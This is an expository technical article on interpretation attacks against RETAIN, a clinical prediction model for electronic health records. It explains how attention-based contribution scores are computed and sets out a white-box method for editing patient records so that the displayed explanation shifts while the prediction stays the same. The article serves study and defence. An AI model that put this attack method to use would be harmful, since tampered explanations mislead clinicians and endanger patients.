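# Changing the attention-based explanations of clinical prediction models such as RETAIN without changing the prediction

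## Clinical prediction models and their explanations

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely an outcome is, such as death during a stay in intensive care, from the diagnoses, drugs, laboratory values and vital signs in a patient's electronic health record (EHR). Many of these models are neural networks, which learn their calculations from data on thousands of past patients. These calculations are far too long for a doctor to check by hand, so some researchers have built models that also show which visits and measurements led to each prediction. RETAIN, which Choi and colleagues published in 2016, is a well-known example. *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records* (Razmi, Lou and colleagues, 2023) showed that small edits to a record can change the reasons RETAIN displays without changing the prediction.

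In an invented example, a model of this type gives a woman on her second day in intensive care a 77% risk of death and lists her heart rate as the main reason. Someone then changes one laboratory value in her record, a recent reading of creatinine, which is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. When the model runs again, the risk is still 77%, but the main reason listed is now her kidney function, even though her recorded heart rate has not changed.

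| Contribution to the model's score | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Creatinine | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Everything else | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total score | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Risk of death | 77% | 77% |

A real attack might have to change several values, and the totals would not match this neatly. The example still shows how the explanation can change while the prediction stays the same.

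### The record and the prediction

The model receives a sequential record as a table of numbers, with a row for each hour or visit and a column for each measurement. One cell might hold the heart rate at hour 31, and an attacker edits the record by changing such cells. The records in the RETAIN experiment had 48 hourly rows and 19 columns, or 912 numbers per patient. Many of these numbers were not actual measurements, because hospitals don't draw blood every hour and Razmi and colleagues filled the gaps with averages. They also cut or padded every stay to 48 hours and rescaled each column by its minimum and maximum. Hospital records also contain doctors' notes and images, as Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, but this table included neither.

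The model uses the table to compute a logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula turns the logit $z$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives 50%, and the invented patient's 1.2 gives 77%. The predicted class is either "dies" or "survives". Razmi and colleagues use the common rule of computing one logit per class and predicting the class with the largest logit. With only two classes, $z$ is the difference between the two logits, so the predicted class is "dies" when the probability of death is above 50%.

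A hospital can choose its decision threshold, the risk above which a patient triggers an alert. It may set the threshold at 20% rather than 50%, because a missed death is worse than a false alarm. The threshold affects what counts as "the same prediction". If the patient's logit fell from 1.2 to 0.1, her risk would fall from 77% to 52%. Her predicted class would still be "dies", but she would no longer trigger an alert at a hospital with a 60% threshold. Razmi and colleagues define the prediction by its class and use no threshold, so the basic form of their attack permits such a drop, although they also built versions meant to keep the logits closer to their original values.

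### Attention weights and other explanations

In logistic regression, each measurement has a fixed coefficient, and its contribution to the logit is the coefficient times the value. The contribution of the heart rate, for example, can change only if the heart rate changes. In a model with attention, that contribution can change even when the heart rate stays the same.

Attention is a step inside a neural network that uses the input to compute a weight for each part of it. The network gives each hour of the input a score, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average the information from all the hours. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total. For example, if three hours have scores of 0, 0 and 1, their weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. If an edit to the third hour lowers its score to 0,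 all three weights become 0.33. The first hour's weight rises by more than half, even though the edit did not change that hour.

RETAIN computes one weight per hour in this way and adds a further set of weights within each hour. It uses both to calculate a contribution score for every cell of the table, which is the signed amount that one measurement at one time adds to the logit. A negative score lowers the predicted probability of the outcome, as the use of a helpful drug might. These scores are the explanation a doctor would see, and the attack targets them.

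RETAIN's explanation is built-in (sometimes called "ante-hoc"), meaning it consists of quantities the model uses to compute its prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the prediction. Gradient-based post-hoc methods measure how fast the output would change if each input moved slightly, and mark the inputs with the largest effect. SHAP, another post-hoc method, gives each input a share of the prediction by comparing the model's output with and without that input across many combinations of the other inputs.

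Recent cancer research that uses health records mostly explains models post hoc, by applying SHAP to tree-based models, according to Yang and Liu (2026) in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*. They also note a dispute over whether attention weights are reliable explanations. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) examines whether adding attention to a clinical model makes its explanations more faithful, meaning that the inputs they mark do influence the prediction. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee resistance to tampering, because an explanation can accurately describe what the model computed and still change completely after a small edit.

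An attacker who changes a built-in explanation tends to change the prediction too, because the model uses the same weights for both. Razmi and colleagues found that their changes to the explanation sometimes flipped the predicted class, and they had to add a correction to the procedure. The shared weights made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

### Interpretation attacks

A conventional adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that alters the predicted class. Health-record models are also vulnerable to such changes. *SurvAttack* (2024), for example, alters patient records to mislead survival models, which rank patients by how urgent their cases are.

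An interpretation attack leaves the predicted class alone and changes the explanation. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, give a compact definition. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for input $x$, and $f_{expl}(x)$ its explanation. The attacker looks for an altered input $x^* = x + \Delta x$ such that

- the change is small, $\lVert \Delta x \rVert \le \epsilon$, for some chosen limit $\epsilon$;
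- the output is the same, $f(x^*) = f(x)$;
- the explanation $f_{expl}(x^*)$ differs from $f_{expl}(x)$.

The definition does not specify how the explanation should differ. An attacker may accept any large change or aim for a target explanation, meaning a particular set of contribution scores. Razmi and colleagues used targets, such as another patient's scores, because the result then looks like an explanation that a real patient could have. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes the reverse, in which attacks force a wrong prediction while keeping the explanation close to the original.

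*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) defines white-box access as complete knowledge of a model's structure, parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Razmi and colleagues find their edits by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes to the record in the direction that most improves the attack. The natural way to do this uses the model's parameters, so their result applies to an attacker with white-box access, such as an insider or anyone who holds a copy of the trained model. A black-box version is conceivable, since some methods estimate gradients from queries alone, but their experiments do not test one.

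### Where the idea came from

Concern about unstable explanations began with image models and at first had little to do with attackers. Kindermans and colleagues reported in 2017 that most gradient-style explanations of image models shift under simple transformations of the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured the problem more generally in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. For a given input, they searched nearby inputs for the one whose explanation changed most relative to the change in the input. In one case, they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that it was nearly indistinguishable from the original. The model's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the explanation was very different. SHAP and the similar method LIME were less stable on the whole than the gradient methods. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou then used this instability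 to deliberately attack image explanations.

An unstable explanation may not be faulty. If the invented patient's creatinine really had risen, a good model's explanation should give more weight to her kidneys, and the new explanation correctly describes what the model did with the edited record. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise a similar point when they ask whether an explanation should be steadier than the model it explains. Their answer depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer debugging the model wants an exact trace from output back to input, quirks included. Someone who wants to learn about the thing being modelled needs explanations that rest on stable features, and may need them to be even steadier than the model. A doctor wants to learn about the patient, so the edited explanation misleads her even if it describes the model's arithmetic accurately, because part of the record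 is false.

The work described so far concerned post-hoc methods. One response was to build models that explain themselves. In 2019, Zheng and colleagues attacked two such models, both of which recognise handwritten digits. The models first extract a few "concepts" from the image, such as resemblance to a stored example, and then combine them using a set of weights. The designers had tried to keep the weights stable but not the concepts, so Zheng and colleagues targeted the concepts. They altered a picture of a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2, while the model's prediction stayed the same.

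The other model is the more telling case because its weights are constants. Its explanation is a list of distances between the image and stored example digits. Before the attack, the stored digit nearest to a picture of a 2 was a 2. After the attack, the nearest was a 0, but the model still labelled the picture a 2. An attack can therefore change a model's explanation even when the model uses that explanation to reach its answer and part of the formula is fixed.

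Razmi and colleagues applied the idea to health records in 2023. To their knowledge, theirs was the first interpretation attack on predictive models that use sequential EHRs, and nothing in the later literature discussed here contradicts that. They give a plausible account of why nobody had tried it before. Most attack methods targeted gradient explanations of images, whereas models for health records tend to produce the explanation and prediction together. The usual measures for images also suit health records poorly, because neighbouring pixels are much alike, while a heart rate and a creatinine level mean different things and a value from the last hour usually matters more than one from the first.

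The direct evidence is limited to one model (RETAIN), one dataset (MIMIC-III, a public research database of intensive-care records) and one research group. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Defensive Machine Learning Techniques for Countering Adversarial Attacks* (Razmi Marani, 2023), includes a chapter on the attack, but that chapter reports essentially the same experiments and should not count as a second confirmation. Razmi Marani calls the choice of RETAIN a proof of concept and leaves more advanced attention models to future research.

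As of October 2026, no published replication of the attack is known, nor any extension of it to another health-record model, although the code is public and researchers can apply for access to MIMIC-III. *eXIAA* (2025) presents a black-box attack on the explanations of image models and suggests that the approach could carry over to time series and tabular data, but does not test it on patient data. Yang and Liu recommend RETAIN-like models for cancer records in which the timing of treatment matters, and they also ask developers to check how stable explanations are when the input changes slightly. A check that uses random changes would be simple to run, but it could easily miss the particular edits that an attacker with the model's gradients would find.

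## How RETAIN computes a prediction and its explanation

RETAIN contains two recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a record one visit at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each visit. By the last visit, the hidden state blends information from the whole record. This helps the network predict well but makes it very hard to trace the prediction back to one diagnosis or blood test. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) wanted the accuracy of a recurrent network with explanations closer to those of logistic regression. They used the recurrent networks only to compute attention weights, while the measurements themselves reach the logit through multiplication and addition.

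Unlike RETAIN, earlier attention models ran a recurrent network over the visits first and then put attention weights on its hidden states. The weight for the fifth visit therefore applies to a hidden state that also carries information from the first four, so a large weight doesn't show that the fifth visit mattered.

### The five steps

Suppose a record has $T$ visits and the model predicts the outcome after the last one. Let $x_j$ be the list of values recorded at visit $j$, and $x_{j,k}$ the value of measurement $k$ at that visit.

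Step 1 turns each visit into an embedding, a list of $m$ numbers:

$$v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$$

The matrix $W_{emb}$ has one learned column, $W_{emb}[:,k]$, for each measurement $k$. The embedding is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its measurement's value. In their heart-failure test, Choi and colleagues used an embedding of 128 numbers for 615 groups of diagnosis, drug and procedure codes, so many groups shared each coordinate.

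Step 2 computes the visit-level attention. A recurrent network processes the embeddings from newest to oldest and produces a hidden state $g_j$ for each visit. The model converts each hidden state into a raw attention score $e_j$, and a softmax turns the scores into the visit-level weights:

$$e_j = w_\alpha^{\top} g_j + b_\alpha, \qquad (\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_T) = \mathrm{Softmax}(e_1,\dots,e_T)$$

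Step 3 computes the variable-level attention. A separate recurrent network, also running from newest to oldest, produces a hidden state $h_j$ for each visit, and the model computes

$$\beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)$$

Despite its name, the variable-level attention has one entry per coordinate of the embedding, not one per measurement. The tanh function keeps every entry between -1 and 1. A negative entry reverses its coordinate's effect on the prediction, so the same drug or diagnosis can raise the predicted risk in one record and lower it in another.

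Step 4 combines everything into a context vector, a summary of the patient with $m$ numbers:

$$c = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_j\,\beta_j \odot v_j$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Step 5 applies the output layer, $\hat{y} = \mathrm{Softmax}(Wc+b)$, where $W$ has one row per class. For a single yes-or-no outcome such as heart failure, Choi and colleagues used one row, which gives one logit, $z = Wc + b$, and converted it to a probability with the sigmoid function.

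The model learns all its parameters together by reducing its prediction error. This training does not reward explanations for being medically sensible or for staying stable when the record changes slightly.

The reverse order in steps 2 and 3 imitates a doctor who starts with the latest visit and works back. It also lets a model that updates its prediction after every visit revise the weight of an old visit when new information arrives. In forward order, the hidden state for the first visit would depend on that visit alone, so its raw attention score would never change.

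The order also determines which visits' attention an edit to the record can change. The hidden states for visit $j$ depend only on visit $j$ and later visits. An edit to the latest visit can therefore change the raw attention score and variable-level attention of every visit. An edit to the first visit can change only that visit's raw score and variable-level attention, but a change in its raw score still changes every visit-level weight because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1.

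### From the logit to the contribution scores

To find how much each measurement adds to the logit, substitute the context vector into the output layer, and then replace each embedding with its sum of columns:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z &= b + W\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\beta_j\odot v_j \\
&= b + \sum_{j}\alpha_j W\Big(\beta_j\odot\sum_{k}x_{j,k}W_{emb}[:,k]\Big) \\
&= b + \sum_{j}\sum_{k}\alpha_j W\big(\beta_j\odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k}
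\end{aligned}
$$

Each term in the last line belongs to one measurement at one visit. That term is the contribution score:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j W\big(\beta_j\odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k}$$

The part before $x_{j,k}$ works like a coefficient in logistic regression, except that the model computes a new one for every patient and visit. If codes are recorded only as present (1) or absent (0), the score of a present code equals its coefficient. For continuous variables such as heart rate, the score is the coefficient multiplied by the value.

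The derivation also gives a sum rule. For a model with one output, the contribution scores add up exactly to the logit minus the bias:

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\omega_{j,k} = z - b$$

The scores add up by construction for every record, including a tampered one, so checking that they do would never detect an attack.

With a two-class softmax, every measurement has two scores, one for "dies" and one for "survives". The probability of death depends only on the difference between the two logits, $z_1$ for "dies" and $z_0$ for "survives". Subtracting one class from the other gives the same sum rule for the differences:

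$$z_1 - z_0 = (b_1-b_0) + \sum_{j}\sum_{k}\big(\omega^{(1)}_{j,k}-\omega^{(0)}_{j,k}\big)$$

A score for one class can mislead on its own. If a creatinine reading adds 0.5 to the logit for "dies" and 0.8 to the logit for "survives", it lowers the predicted risk of death, although its score for "dies" is positive. Only the difference between the two scores has a fixed meaning, because adding the same numbers to both rows of $W$ would change the scores for both classes without changing any probability.

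### Why the embedding is linear

The derivation works because the embedding in step 1 is linear, so the formula can split it into one piece per measurement. Applying a nonlinear function to the embedding would prevent this split. For example, if one coordinate of the embedding equals heart rate minus blood pressure, and their rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.9, the coordinate is -0.3. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with 0, so the coordinate would add nothing to the logit. Under the contribution formula, heart rate would still contribute 0.6 and blood pressure -0.9, before multiplying by the attention and output weights, so their sum would no longer match what the coordinate adds to the logit.

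This happens in at least one published descendant of RETAIN, *PredictPTB* (AlSaad, Malluhi and Boughorbel, 2022), which was developed to predict preterm birth from the records of 222,436 deliveries. Its embedding includes a nonlinear function and an added constant, but its contribution formula is the linear one. The contribution scores therefore need not add up to the logit minus the bias, unless the nonlinear function and the constant make no difference.

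A linear embedding cannot represent an interaction, such as a drug that is dangerous only for patients with failing kidneys, and it ignores the order of events. The model can learn interactions and the effects of order only through its attention weights. Choi and colleagues intended this, and they describe the attention networks as responsible for a considerable part of the prediction.

### A worked patient

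An invented patient has two visits and two measurements, heart rate and creatinine, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the embedding is the identity matrix, so $v_j = x_j$ and each entry of $\beta_j$ applies to one measurement. The output weights are $W = (2, 2)$ and the bias is -1. The attention networks give visit weights $\alpha = (0.25, 0.75)$, and $\beta_j = (0.8, 0.5)$ at both visits. Each contribution score is then the product of four numbers.

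| Measurement | Value | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Output weight | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, visit 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Creatinine, visit 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Heart rate, visit 2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.08 |
| Creatinine, visit 2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 |

The scores add up to 1.78. Adding the bias gives a logit of 0.78, which corresponds to a risk of about 69%. A doctor would see the latest heart rate as the main reason, with about 61% of the total score.

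The first creatinine reading is twice as high as the second, but it gets the smaller score because its visit has a third as much attention. If both visits had equal attention, the first reading would get the larger score.

### What the scores leave out

Choi and colleagues describe the contribution score as a way to see how the prediction responds to a change in the input, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ held "fixed as the attention of doctors". But changing any measurement can also change the attention weights. The scores therefore break down the computed logit exactly, but they don't fully capture how it would change if a value were different. For example, deleting the invented patient's latest heart rate would not necessarily lower her logit by 1.08.

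The derivative of the logit with respect to one value shows what is missing. It measures how fast the logit changes when that value changes slightly, and the product rule splits it into three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{j,k}} ={}& \alpha_j W\big(\beta_j\odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big) \\
&+ \sum_{l=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\alpha_l}{\partial x_{j,k}}\,W(\beta_l\odot v_l) \\
&+ \sum_{l=1}^{j}\alpha_l\,W\Big(\frac{\partial\beta_l}{\partial x_{j,k}}\odot v_l\Big)
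\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the coefficient in RETAIN's contribution score. The second line accounts for the change in visit-level attention, and the third for the change in variable-level attention. RETAIN's explanation leaves out both. The sum in the third line stops at visit $j$ because the networks run backwards in time, so an edit to visit $j$ cannot affect the variable-level attention of later visits.

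The second line can be small even when the visit-level attention changes a lot. Write $s_l = W(\beta_l\odot v_l)$ for the total that visit $l$ would add to the logit if it had all the attention. When the raw attention score $e_l$ rises, the softmax takes weight from the other visits, and the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_l} = \alpha_l\big(s_l - (z-b)\big)$$

Here $z-b$ is the attention-weighted average of the visit totals. For the invented patient, the totals are 1.60 for the first visit and 1.84 for the second, with an average of 1.78. The second total is only 0.06 above the average, so raising that visit's raw attention score increases the logit at a rate of $0.75 \times 0.06 = 0.045$. The score of the first visit's heart rate falls at a rate of 0.15, more than three times as fast, although that heart rate has not changed. When visits have similar totals, moving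 attention between them changes the explanation much more than the predicted risk.

The contribution scores also depend on what an input of zero represents. For a diagnosis code, zero means that the code is absent, so a score of zero makes sense. Continuous measurements are usually rescaled by their minimum and maximum, which turns the lowest value in the dataset into 0. The slowest heart rate in the data therefore always gets a score of zero, although a very slow heart rate can be as dangerous as a very fast one.

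### The original tests

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, an American health system. In the main test, the model predicted heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures of the previous 18 months. They used 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 controls who did not, and held back 15% of them for the final test. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

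| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7900 |
| Neural network without recurrence | 0.8256 |
| Plain recurrent network | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network with reverse-time visit-level attention only | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 |

The standard error is about 0.008, so the last three results are indistinguishable. RETAIN therefore gave explanations without a measurable loss of accuracy on this task. The first two models were at a disadvantage because they received only counts of each code, with no information about order. On a second task, predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, RETAIN did slightly worse than the plain recurrent network. Its ten most likely diagnoses included 67.7% of the correct ones on average, compared with 69.1% for the recurrent network.

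There was much less evidence for the explanations. Choi and colleagues examined RETAIN's explanation for one heart-failure patient from the test set, who had skin problems first and then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN predicted a 24.7% risk of heart failure. The recent heart diagnoses had large contribution scores and the old skin problems had scores close to zero, which makes medical sense.

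Choi and colleagues then reversed the order of the visits. The risk fell to 9.0%, and the heart diagnoses, now in the distant past, had smaller scores. In a separate version of the record, they added two drugs that treat an irregular heartbeat. The drugs received negative scores, and the risk fell to 21.7%. The scores for the irregular heartbeat and the valve disease at the last visit also fell, even though those diagnoses were unchanged.

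Editing another part of the record leaves the value of a diagnosis code that is present at 1, so the code's score can fall only if the attention weights change. The original paper therefore already had an example in which editing one part of a record changed the explanation of another. Choi and colleagues presented this as a strength, since a sensible model should take treatment into account. They judged the explanations by whether they looked right for this patient, and did not test how stable the explanations were under small changes.

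In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) later tested RETAIN's explanations on synthetic data for which they knew which inputs mattered. In the simplest test, each record had three signals, and the label changed as soon as the first signal spiked, so a good explanation should rank that spike highest. RETAIN's AUC for this ranking was 0.249, worse than chance, while seven other methods scored between 0.926 and 0.968. In two harder tests, RETAIN and most of the other methods scored close to chance.

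They also tested explanations of death predictions on MIMIC-III, the database that Razmi and colleagues later used for the attack. For patients whose risk changed sharply, they replaced the 50 values that each method ranked as most important with earlier readings. If the ranking is right, this replacement should make the predictions much less accurate. The AUC fell by 0.032 with RETAIN's ranking and by 0.056 to 0.133 with the other methods' rankings.

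These comparisons are somewhat unfair to RETAIN because the other methods explained a separate recurrent network, while RETAIN's scores describe only its own calculation. A RETAIN model that had learned the task badly, or in a different way, would do poorly even if its scores described it correctly. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that RETAIN's scores identify the values that matter medically.

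### Later versions and current use

Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018) worked with medical experts to design RetainEX, the most developed of several extensions of RETAIN, as part of *RetainVis*, a visual tool for exploring patient records. RetainEX includes the time between visits and runs its recurrent networks in both directions, so an edit to any visit can directly affect the attention on every other visit. When a user adds or removes a code, the software reruns the whole model, so the new prediction includes the effect of changes in attention, which a contribution score leaves out.

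RetainEX also lets users change the explanation. If a doctor thinks a diagnosis deserves more weight, the software adjusts the model's parameters until the diagnosis's contribution score rises. Kwon and colleagues gave the model two embeddings for this purpose, one for computing attention and one for computing the output. The software adjusts only the second, so the attention weights stay the same. An interpretation attack changes the patient's record instead of the model's parameters.

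Other versions changed the attention itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018) treats RETAIN's attention scores as random quantities instead of single numbers. AlSaad and colleagues removed the visit-level attention because they considered it redundant. Their model no longer divides a fixed total of attention among visits, but the variable-level attention still depends on other visits, so an edit can change the scores of unedited codes.

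RETAIN has also been used with continuous measurements, which are closer to the hourly intensive-care data in the attack. *Interpreting Deep Glucose Predictive Models for Diabetic People Using RETAIN* (2020) used it to forecast blood sugar 30 minutes ahead, though in only five patients. *Contrastive Learning Improves Critical Event Prediction in COVID-19 Patients* (2021) reused RETAIN's contribution formula to explain predictions of critical events.

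By 2026, RETAIN was mainly a baseline for newer models. *ReToP* (2026) uses it this way, as does *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026), which compares it with a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers. Du, Adamek and colleagues first trained the transformer on records from a database of 75 million patients. RETAIN had a lower AUC than the transformer on 13 of 14 tasks in a public benchmark. On a separate task of predicting which patients would lose control of their asthma, RETAIN scored 0.593, about the same as logistic regression (0.594) and well below the transformer (0.682).

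The quality of RETAIN's explanations varied between tasks. Du and colleagues found that none of its top-ranked features for predicting anaemia test results had a clear link to anaemia. For asthma, its top features largely agreed with those of the other models and with medical knowledge.

*RASPER* (2026) and *RePrompT* (2026) use RETAIN as a component that turns a patient's coded history into a list of numbers, which *RePrompT* combines with a large language model. RETAIN's contribution formula does not explain the final prediction of such a system, because the numbers then pass through another complicated model. None of these studies reports that a hospital shows RETAIN's contribution scores to doctors in routine care.

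## How an edited record changes the explanation but not the prediction

In the worked example, the invented patient had a logit of 0.78, and her latest heart rate had the largest contribution score. Now suppose her creatinine at visit 2 is raised from 0.4 to 0.7 and the rest of the record is unchanged. The example assumes, without running a real network, that this edit shifts the variable-level attention at visit 2 from (0.8, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.8), which gives heart rate less weight and creatinine more. The edit could also change the visit-level attention and the weights at visit 1, but the example keeps those fixed.

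| Contribution score | Original record | Edited record, attention frozen | Edited record, attention recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, visit 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Creatinine, visit 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Heart rate, visit 2 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Creatinine, visit 2 | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.84 |
| Sum of scores | 1.78 | 2.005 | 1.78 |
| Logit | 0.78 | 1.005 | 0.78 |
| Risk | 69% | 73% | 69% |

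A doctor would see the last column, where the risk is still 69% but creatinine has replaced heart rate as the main reason. The recorded heart rate is still 0.9, and visit 2 still has 75% of the visit-level attention. A display that showed only visit-level attention would look the same before and after the edit.

The middle column holds the attention fixed, as Choi and colleagues do when they interpret the scores. The extra creatinine then adds 0.225 to the logit, and heart rate keeps the highest score. When the attention changes with the edit, the heart rate's score falls by 0.54 and the creatinine's score rises by a further 0.315. Together these two changes lower the logit by 0.225, which cancels the direct effect of the edit. The cancellation is exact only because the example uses convenient numbers, and a real attacker has to search for edits that come close to cancelling.

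The attack therefore works through the attention's response to the edit. The same point follows from the contribution formula. Take the score of measurement $m$ at visit $l$, and ask how fast it changes when the attacker edits a different cell, $x_{j,k}$:

$$
\frac{\partial \omega_{l,m}}{\partial x_{j,k}} = x_{l,m}\left[\frac{\partial\alpha_l}{\partial x_{j,k}}\,W\big(\beta_l\odot W_{emb}[:,m]\big)+\alpha_l\,W\Big(\frac{\partial\beta_l}{\partial x_{j,k}}\odot W_{emb}[:,m]\Big)\right]
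$$

Both terms contain a change in attention, so the whole expression is zero when attention is frozen. Because of the factor $x_{l,m}$ in front, a cell whose value is 0 has a score of 0 whatever the attention weights are. An attacker who wants that cell to appear as a reason therefore has to edit the cell itself.

### How much an attacker can change

Razmi and colleagues used records with 19 measurements over 48 hours, so each patient has 912 contribution scores. These scores add up to the logit minus the bias, so keeping the logit constant fixes only their sum. An attacker who could set the scores directly could give 911 of them any values and then choose the last one to keep the sum the same.

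An attacker has even more freedom if only the predicted class must stay the same. The invented patient's bias is -1, so the model predicts death whenever her scores add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.78, so an attacker could remove almost 0.78 from the total without changing the class.

A logistic regression with 912 inputs also has 912 contributions and one sum, so this count doesn't explain the weakness by itself. The models differ in what an edit can do. In logistic regression, a single edit changes the logit unless the coefficient is zero, and keeping the logit constant takes at least one more edit to compensate. Only the contributions of altered values change, so a doctor who compared the newly prominent reasons with the original laboratory reports could find the false entries.

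In RETAIN, one edit can change the scores of many cells, and its direct effect on the logit can cancel out its effect through the attention. The new main reason for the prediction may even be a genuine measurement that the attacker never changed, so a doctor who checked it would find it correct.

The contribution formula barely restricts the pattern of scores within an hour. The attacked model used an embedding of 128 numbers, so each hour has 128 entries of variable-level attention but only 19 measurements. Unless the learned embedding columns are redundant, some choice of those 128 entries can produce any relative pattern among the 19 coefficients. But the attacker can't choose the entries freely, because the trained networks compute them from the record. Nobody has published an account of which patterns small edits to the record can produce.

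The figure of 912 is also too high for many patients. The prepared data came from Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), who report a median record length of 32 hours in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*. They padded shorter records at the beginning with a special value, so a patient with a 32-hour record has only 608 cells with real or estimated measurements. That still leaves hundreds of scores to rearrange.

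### What the attacker has

The attacker has the trained model's parameters and can change its inputs. The attacker searches for changes to the prepared table, after someone has filled the gaps and rescaled the columns, which is more convenient than changing the hospital's own records. Sun and colleagues filled each gap with the average of the patient's other readings for that measurement. Suppose a patient has four creatinine readings in 48 hours, and someone raises one of them in the original record by the equivalent of 0.4 on the rescaled range. The average rises by 0.1, and so do all 44 filled-in cells. The total change across the column is then 4.8 instead of 0.4, and the attention may respond quite differently.

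The data preparation also removed outliers, usually replacing them with the previous hour's value, so an extreme false reading might never reach the model. An attacker who edits the prepared table avoids both problems but needs access to the software between the hospital database and the model. The reported experiments don't cover an attacker who can change only the original readings.

### The three goals

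The attack turns its goals into one quantity to minimise. Write $X$ for the original record, $\tilde{X}$ for the edited one, $\omega(\tilde X)$ for the edited record's contribution scores and $\omega^\dagger$ for the target explanation. The model gives class $i$ the logit $z_i$, and $c^*$ is the class it predicted for the original record. Razmi and colleagues look for the edited record that minimises

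$$
\begin{aligned}
&\lambda_{exp}\,\lVert \omega(\tilde X)-\omega^\dagger\rVert \;+\; \lambda_{size}\,\lVert \tilde X-X\rVert_1 \\
&\quad+\;\lambda_{pred}\,\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i\neq c^*} z_i(\tilde X)-z_{c^*}(\tilde X)\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term is the distance between the displayed explanation and the target. The second is the total size of the edits, and the third is a penalty for changing the predicted class. The attack weights $\lambda_{exp}$, $\lambda_{size}$ and $\lambda_{pred}$ set how much each term counts. Razmi and colleagues call them alpha, gamma and beta, which would be confusing here because alpha and beta also denote attention.

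The invented patient illustrates the trade-off between the terms. Suppose the target gives heart rate 0.50 and creatinine 0.90 at visit 2, and keeps both scores at visit 1 at 0.20. The formula doesn't specify how to measure the distance in the first term, so the distance here is the sum of the absolute differences. The original explanation is 1.18 away from the target, and the edited one is 0.10 away. The edit has a size of 0.3 and doesn't change the class. If all three attack weights are 1, the quantity falls from 1.18 to 0.40, so the edit is worthwhile. If $\lambda_{size}$ is above 3.6 and the other weights stay at 1, the penalty for the edit's size exceeds the reduction in distance, and leaving the record alone is the better of the two options.

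### Choosing a target

The target can be the scores of a randomly selected patient or, as Razmi and colleagues also suggest, the average scores of patients in a different class. If the model predicts that a patient will die, for example, the target could be the average scores of patients it predicts will survive.

An attacker could also use no target and push the scores as far as possible from the original ones by replacing the first term with minus the distance between the new and old explanations. This distance has no natural upper limit, so the search may produce large scores in a pattern that no patient would have. A target taken from real patients makes this less likely, although an average over thousands of patients may not look like any one of them.

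An attacker can approach a target from the other class but can't match it exactly without changing the prediction, because the sum rule says that the scores and the bias add up to the logit. Suppose the invented patient's target comes from someone with a logit of -1.2. With a bias of -1, that person's scores add up to -0.2. If the attacker matched them exactly, the invented patient's logit would also be -1.2, and the model would predict survival instead of "dies".

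The same is true of an average over patients whose logits are all negative, because the average logit is also negative. The conflict is certain if the scores describe the difference between the two classes, as they do in a model with one output. If the display uses the scores for only one class of a two-class model, matching the target fixes only that class's logit, and the predicted class may stay the same. In a single-output model, a target from a patient with the same predicted class avoids the conflict, but the displayed risk would still move towards that patient's risk.

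### Why the edits should be few

The L1 norm in the second term adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. The usual choices for images are the L2 norm, which squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root, and the L∞ norm, which counts only the largest change. The three norms favour different edits:

| Edit | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value changed by 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
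| Thirty values changed by 0.01 each | 0.30 | 0.055 | 0.01 |

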